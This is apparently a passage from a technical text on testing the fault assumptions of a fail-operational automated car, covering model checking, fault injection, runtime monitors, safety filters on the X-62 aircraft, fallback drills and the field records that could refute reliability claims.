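Improving the primary appears to be the best use of effort, but the table is based on the assumption that 1% of its remaining errors still get past the monitor. Retraining may remove mostly easy errors, which the monitor would have caught. If all the situations in which both the primary and the monitor fail remained, the accident rate would fall only to about 1.05 × 10⁻⁵, even though the primary made half as many errors. The designers should therefore check which errors a new version has stopped making before they use its lower error rate in the calculation.

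## Testing the fault assumptions

The accident rates calculated for the motorway car are only as reliable as the fault hypothesis behind them. Engineers have to check that the car survives every fault in the hypothesis, and that the hypothesis includes the faults that occur on real roads. They can do much of the first check with a computer model before building the car, but they need experiments and road records for the second.

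### Going through every combination

In the motorway car, the primary, the monitor and the fallback can each be correct, silent or wrong, and each half of the decision unit can be correct or silent. This gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 108 combinations, of which 9 have at most one fault and 34 have at most two.

An engineer could go through those 34 by hand. Of the 25 with exactly two faults, two allow a dangerous path to reach the brakes and steering. In one, the primary proposes the path and a wrong monitor approves it. In the other, the primary is healthy, but a wrong monitor rejects its path and approves a dangerous one from a wrong fallback. The second case is easy to overlook because the primary detects the lorry correctly.

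Varying the timing and order of the faults multiplies the number of cases. The car takes about 66 cycles to cover the 200 m to the lorry, and if each fault can begin in any of them, the 25 pairs become about 109,000 cases. A "wrong" primary can also send a safe path, a dangerous path or nothing to each of three receivers, which gives 27 possibilities per cycle and about 2 × 10¹⁴ over one second.

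Even one faulty monitor might make one half of the decision unit select the primary's path and the other half select the fallback's. Both paths are safe, but if the steering followed one and the brakes the other, the car would follow a mixture that nobody had checked. According to TrustMotion, the receivers in Kopetz's design select one output per cycle, but someone still has to show that they all select the same one.

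Engineers test the fault assumptions with a model checker, a program that works out every state a model can reach from its starting state. If one of those states violates a requirement, the program returns the steps that lead there.

### Exhaustive fault simulation

*Model Checking a Fault-Tolerant Startup Algorithm* (Steiner, Rushby and colleagues, 2004) applies model checking to a time-triggered network whose computers have just been switched on and must agree on whose turn it is to send. Two central hubs relay their messages, and one computer or one hub may be faulty.

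The team gave the model six settings for how severely a computer could fail. At the lowest setting, a faulty computer could only stop sending messages. At the highest, it could send correct messages, false messages, noise or nothing on each of two channels, in any combination and at any time. With five computers, this allows about 5 × 10⁴⁶ different fault sequences during the slowest start-up. The method is feasible only because many of these sequences lead to the same states. One version of the model had about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ reachable states.

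At the highest setting, the checker took 15 minutes to prove that running computers always agree on the time and 11.5 hours to prove that every healthy computer eventually joins in.

Checking also justified the seemingly wasteful rule that a computer ignores the first start message it receives. In a model without the rule, the checker found a sequence in which two computers send start messages at almost the same time and a faulty hub forwards one of them only to the healthy hub. Some computers then start running while the healthy hub stays out of step with them.

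A fault hypothesis should state the proof's limits. Time in the model advances in whole slots, and Steiner and colleagues couldn't prove that this simplification is sound. They gained some confidence by removing protective mechanisms and confirming that the checker found the expected failures each time. They also had to exclude cases in which the computers start up on a faulty hub before the healthy one is running, so the hubs must be switched on first.

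Steiner later used the same method to check Kopetz's four-part design. Steiner's description lists the permitted failure modes but includes no model or state count, so outsiders can't verify which wrong outputs the check covered.

### A proof for several faults

*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* goes beyond single faults. Its car has a main channel, a simpler safety channel with its own sensors, and four degraded modes:

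- **Detour:** the safety channel has failed, and the main channel drives to a garage.
- **Comfort Stop:** the main channel has a fault, and the safety channel pulls over gently.
- **Safe Stop:** the safety channel cuts the main controller's power and stops quickly, in its lane if necessary.
- **Emergency Stop:** the main controller brakes without looking at the road.

In one example, a sensor fails, and the software that monitors it fails before it can report the problem. A higher monitoring layer detects this failure and shuts that software down, and the car begins a Comfort Stop. Then the safety controller stops responding too, so the car makes an Emergency Stop.

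The final model had over a billion states. The checker proved that the system never gets stuck, that exactly one non-faulty component is in control at all times, and that the car moves to the next degraded mode when it has to.

An earlier version did get stuck. The safety controller filled the main network with messages about a broken sensor and then failed, so the main controller couldn't order a Detour over the same network. The checker found this only when the network could hold three messages, and the search took more than ten days. The same design had passed every requirement with room for one or two messages, so a proof for one buffer size is weak evidence about a larger one.

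Besides perfect fault detection and a perfect power supply, the study assumes that all faults are permanent, that the safety channel's network never fails, that the safety controller can only fail silently and that mode changes take no time. The model counts the car as safe as soon as a Safe Stop or Emergency Stop begins, so a proof of this kind leaves out the ten seconds that the motorway car's fallback needs to stop. It also leaves out the case where the monitor misreads a lorry, because the model contains no undetected faults.

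### Turning the hypothesis into a test

A proof about a model doesn't show that the finished computer behaves like the model, so engineers check this by fault injection. They cause faults on purpose and observe what happens. Kopetz's ratios of silent to non-silent failures came from such experiments.

In *Qualitative Evaluation of Fault Hypotheses with Non-Intrusive Fault Injection*, Frtunikj, Fröhlich and colleagues translate each entry of a fault hypothesis into a testable condition. Their example is an experimental car platform in which a standby computer must detect within 10 milliseconds that the active one has failed, and take over within another 10. The test makes the active computer's two halves disagree for three cycles. The test fails if both computers are ever in control at once, or if neither is for more than two cycles.

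The measuring code could change the system's timing. The platform therefore reserves a time slot, memory and a network port for this code in every car, so the tested system and the sold one run on the same schedule.

This test overwrites the stored result of the comparison between the two halves, without damaging any memory or processor. It shows that the standby takes over once the platform has recorded a disagreement. A separate test, with faults injected further upstream, is needed to show whether a real fault would produce that record.

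### Breaking the driving software

Early tools for automated cars, such as AVFI (2018) and Kayotee (2019), injected faults into perception, planning and control in simulation. Most random bit flips in a network do no harm, so a random search wastes most of its runs. In 2019, Jha and colleagues argued for Bayesian fault injection, which uses a probabilistic model to guide the choice of faults.

Recent work also tests the driving software on the kind of computer a car might carry. *Argus* (2025) relays the criticism that testing parts in isolation can miss how errors spread from one part to the next. In *FaultGene*, Yuan and Kurdahi (2026) use a test bench where a simulator sends camera images to a small Nvidia computer, which runs the driving software and sends back commands. They delay or drop images, shift the cameras' assumed positions and flip bits in the processors, then count how many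 drives succeed. The results below are for a system with separate perception, planning and control.

| Camera pictures lost | Following a car | Tight bend | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 100% | 97.1% |
| 5% | 97.9% | 96.3% | 73.8% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 88.8% | 54.6% |

A fault hypothesis that allows the same share of lost pictures in every manoeuvre would allow too many for overtaking. The percentages are consistent with 240 drives per entry. If there were 240, even the perfect score is compatible with a true failure rate of about 1.2%.

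Bit flips did the most harm in the control software, which acts directly on the steering and brakes, and the least in perception. The tested software had no separate monitor or fallback, so the results show which faults make the primary channel dangerous but not whether a second channel would catch them.

Yuan and Kurdahi contribute a language model that writes the test scenarios. On new combinations of scenario and fault, 96% of its programs compiled for this system, and 93% of those ran to the end. They estimate that the model cuts the time to prepare tests for one type of fault from 12 hours to ten minutes. For a campaign of 1,000 drives and 20 fault types, the total would fall only from 440 hours to 203, because the drives take 200 hours either way.

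The manoeuvres ranked much the same in the generated tests as in the handmade ones, but the generated tests were milder for overtaking with 10% of pictures lost, where 62% of drives succeeded. During development, the tool reworked scenarios in which the fault caused no visible harm. Its success rates are useful for comparing faults but don't predict how often a car on the road would crash. An engineer still has to specify each type of fault, so the tool can't add one that nobody has imagined.

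### Injecting a misread lorry

Engineers can simulate a learned-model error without finding an image that fools the network. In the tests of *Synergistic Simplex*, the researchers recorded the learned controller's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the way. The car then behaved as if the network had missed the obstacle, and the researchers could test every safety design against the same error.

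Even if the ten successful stops reported earlier for each safety design were a random sample, they would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. They are weaker evidence than a random sample because all the runs took place in clear daylight without traffic. Replay also produces only one kind of error, a complete and lasting miss. A network that detects the lorry in only every third image might brake and release repeatedly, which could be harder for a monitor to assess.

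Neither *Synergistic Simplex* nor Yuan and Kurdahi injected a learned-model error and a hardware fault in the same run. The RSimplex simulation described earlier combined random commands from the primary controller with physical damage, but random commands are easier to recognise as wrong than a smooth path that leads into a lorry.

A combined test for the motorway car would be fairly small. The engineers replay commands to make the primary wrong, then add one of six other faults: the monitor silent or wrong, the fallback silent or wrong, or either half of the decision unit silent. Starting each fault in each of the 66 cycles before the lorry takes about 400 runs. At the 12 minutes per run that Yuan and Kurdahi assume, one bench would finish in 80 hours. The engineers already know that the car will crash in some of the runs with a wrong monitor. The useful result is how late the other faults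 can start with the car still able to stop.

### Running the monitor without authority

Simulated roads contain only what someone put into them. Engineers can test a monitor on real roads by running it in a car with an attentive driver and recording when it would have taken over.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes Have Raider, a 2015 project run by test pilots. A conventional (not learned) controller flew an aircraft into formation with another. The collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, and a human safety pilot was responsible for avoiding a collision.

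Such a trial of the motorway car would quickly reveal false alarms. If the monitor wrongly rejected a path once every 1,000 hours, 1,000 cars driving at once would record about one false alarm an hour. Missed alarms are harder to find because they are noticed only if the driver steps in or someone reviews the recording. The trial also can't show whether the fallback would have stopped the car safely, because the car carried on along a different path.

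### Flights on the X-62

Have Raider used the X-62, a modified F-16 on which the US Air Force tests experimental controllers. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues describe the aircraft's safeguards in their plan for a hypothetical test of a learned controller. A safety filter corrects the controller's commands. If the aircraft leaves a restricted range of flight conditions, automatic trips disconnect the whole experiment, including the filter, and restore the normal F-16 controls. A safety pilot can also take over at any time.

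The plan also allows the lead aircraft to be a simulation that sends its position to the real aircraft by data link, so that early mistakes can't cause a collision. Car engineers could do the same by adding a simulated lorry to a car's sensor data on an empty test track.

Learned controllers have flown on the X-62. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions flights for a military air combat research programme, and a team that took a new type of network from training to live flight within six months. These examples show that such flights are possible, but not how often the protection had to intervene.

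The best-described test of a safety filter on an aircraft used a human pilot in place of the primary controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen et al., 2026) reports 14 test scenarios over five flights. The filter mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre and gives the backup more weight as the aircraft nears a limit on altitude, acceleration or position. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, and the filter kept the aircraft within them every time.

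Deliberate attempts test the filter severely and are more informative than hours of ordinary flying in which it doesn't need to intervene. Fourteen successes are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%. A network might also fail in ways a pilot wouldn't think of, such as reversing its command many times a second.

Some lower-stakes tests use a learned controller as the primary. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tests one in a simulated X-62. The safety filter was designed with a simpler flight model than the simulation uses, so the test also tests the filter's assumptions. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues flew learned controllers on drones that stood in for spacecraft (*Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, 2024).

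### Fallback drills

A fallback that only proposes paths may never have operated the brakes. In a drill, the car deliberately hands control to the fallback in easy conditions, such as on an empty exit road, and checks that it slows down as commanded.

Drills can provide evidence of the fallback's reliability fairly quickly. To show with 95% confidence that the fallback fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 takeovers, a manufacturer needs 30,000 drills without a failure. A thousand cars running one drill a day would complete them in a month. But the result would apply only to the easy conditions of the drills, while real takeovers happen when something has gone wrong.

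Gentle drills also miss some faults. If a fault has halved the car's maximum braking from 6 to 3 m/s², a drill at 2 m/s² will still succeed every time. The car also needs an occasional hard stop, which should take place in a workshop or on a closed road because a hard stop in traffic creates the danger that the fallback is meant to prevent.

### What to test again after a change

Retraining or an update makes some of this evidence out of date. The table suggests which tests the motorway car's engineers should repeat.

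| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the primary | Rate of dangerous paths, errors shared with the monitor, false alarms without authority | Proof of the switching logic, if it allows any output from the primary |
| New version of the monitor | Injected misreadings, shared errors, false alarms | Drills of the fallback's braking |
| New software in the decision unit | Model checking, bit flips, loss of either half | Error rates of the networks |
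| New computer or operating system | Takeover time, bit flips, lost pictures, power cuts | Proof of the switching logic, if failure modes and timing are unchanged |
| Larger message buffers or a new schedule | Model checking, takeover time | Error rates of the networks, if their inputs arrive as before |
| Different brakes or tyres | Stopping distances, the recoverable set, drills | Proof of the switching logic |

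The first row matters, although it is the most tempting to skip because the switching logic tolerates any primary. The accident rate still depends on how often the primary is wrong and on whether the monitor is wrong at the same time. Engineers should therefore keep every scene that has ever misled either network and run both new and old versions on all of them.

### Records that would refute the hypothesis

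Showing that a failure rate is as low as 10⁻⁸ per hour takes hundreds of millions of hours of operation, but a few records can be enough to show that a fault assumption is false.

| Assumption for the motorway car | Record that counts against it |
|---|---|
| Each half of the decision unit can only fall silent | One wrong command from either half |
| A complex region fails 10⁻⁵ times per hour | 20 failures in a million hours, where the assumption predicts 10 |
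| The fallback takes over from a silent primary within about 70 milliseconds | A longer gap in the steering commands |
| The monitor rejects a dangerous path within one cycle of the hazard becoming visible | A driver in a test car brakes for an obstacle while the monitor still approves the path |
| Regions fail independently | The primary and the monitor fail within the same hour |

If the assumed rate is right, the chance of seeing at least 20 failures is only about 0.3%. Double failures are even more informative. A million cars that each drive an hour a day cover 3.65 × 10⁸ hours a year. If the primary and the monitor each fail independently 10⁻⁵ times per hour, both should fail in the same car within the same hour about 0.04 times a year across the fleet. One double failure would be a reason to look for a common cause, and two in a year would make independence very hard to defend.

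To provide this evidence, the car has to store the sensor data, proposed paths, monitor decisions and software versions around each event. It also has to log the hours it runs without an event. The nuclear records lacked those hours for software.

If testing refutes a fault assumption, the system may need a new design. For example, if one half of the decision unit ever sends a wrong command, the other half can't outvote it. According to Kopetz's table, the car then needs three or four units instead of two.
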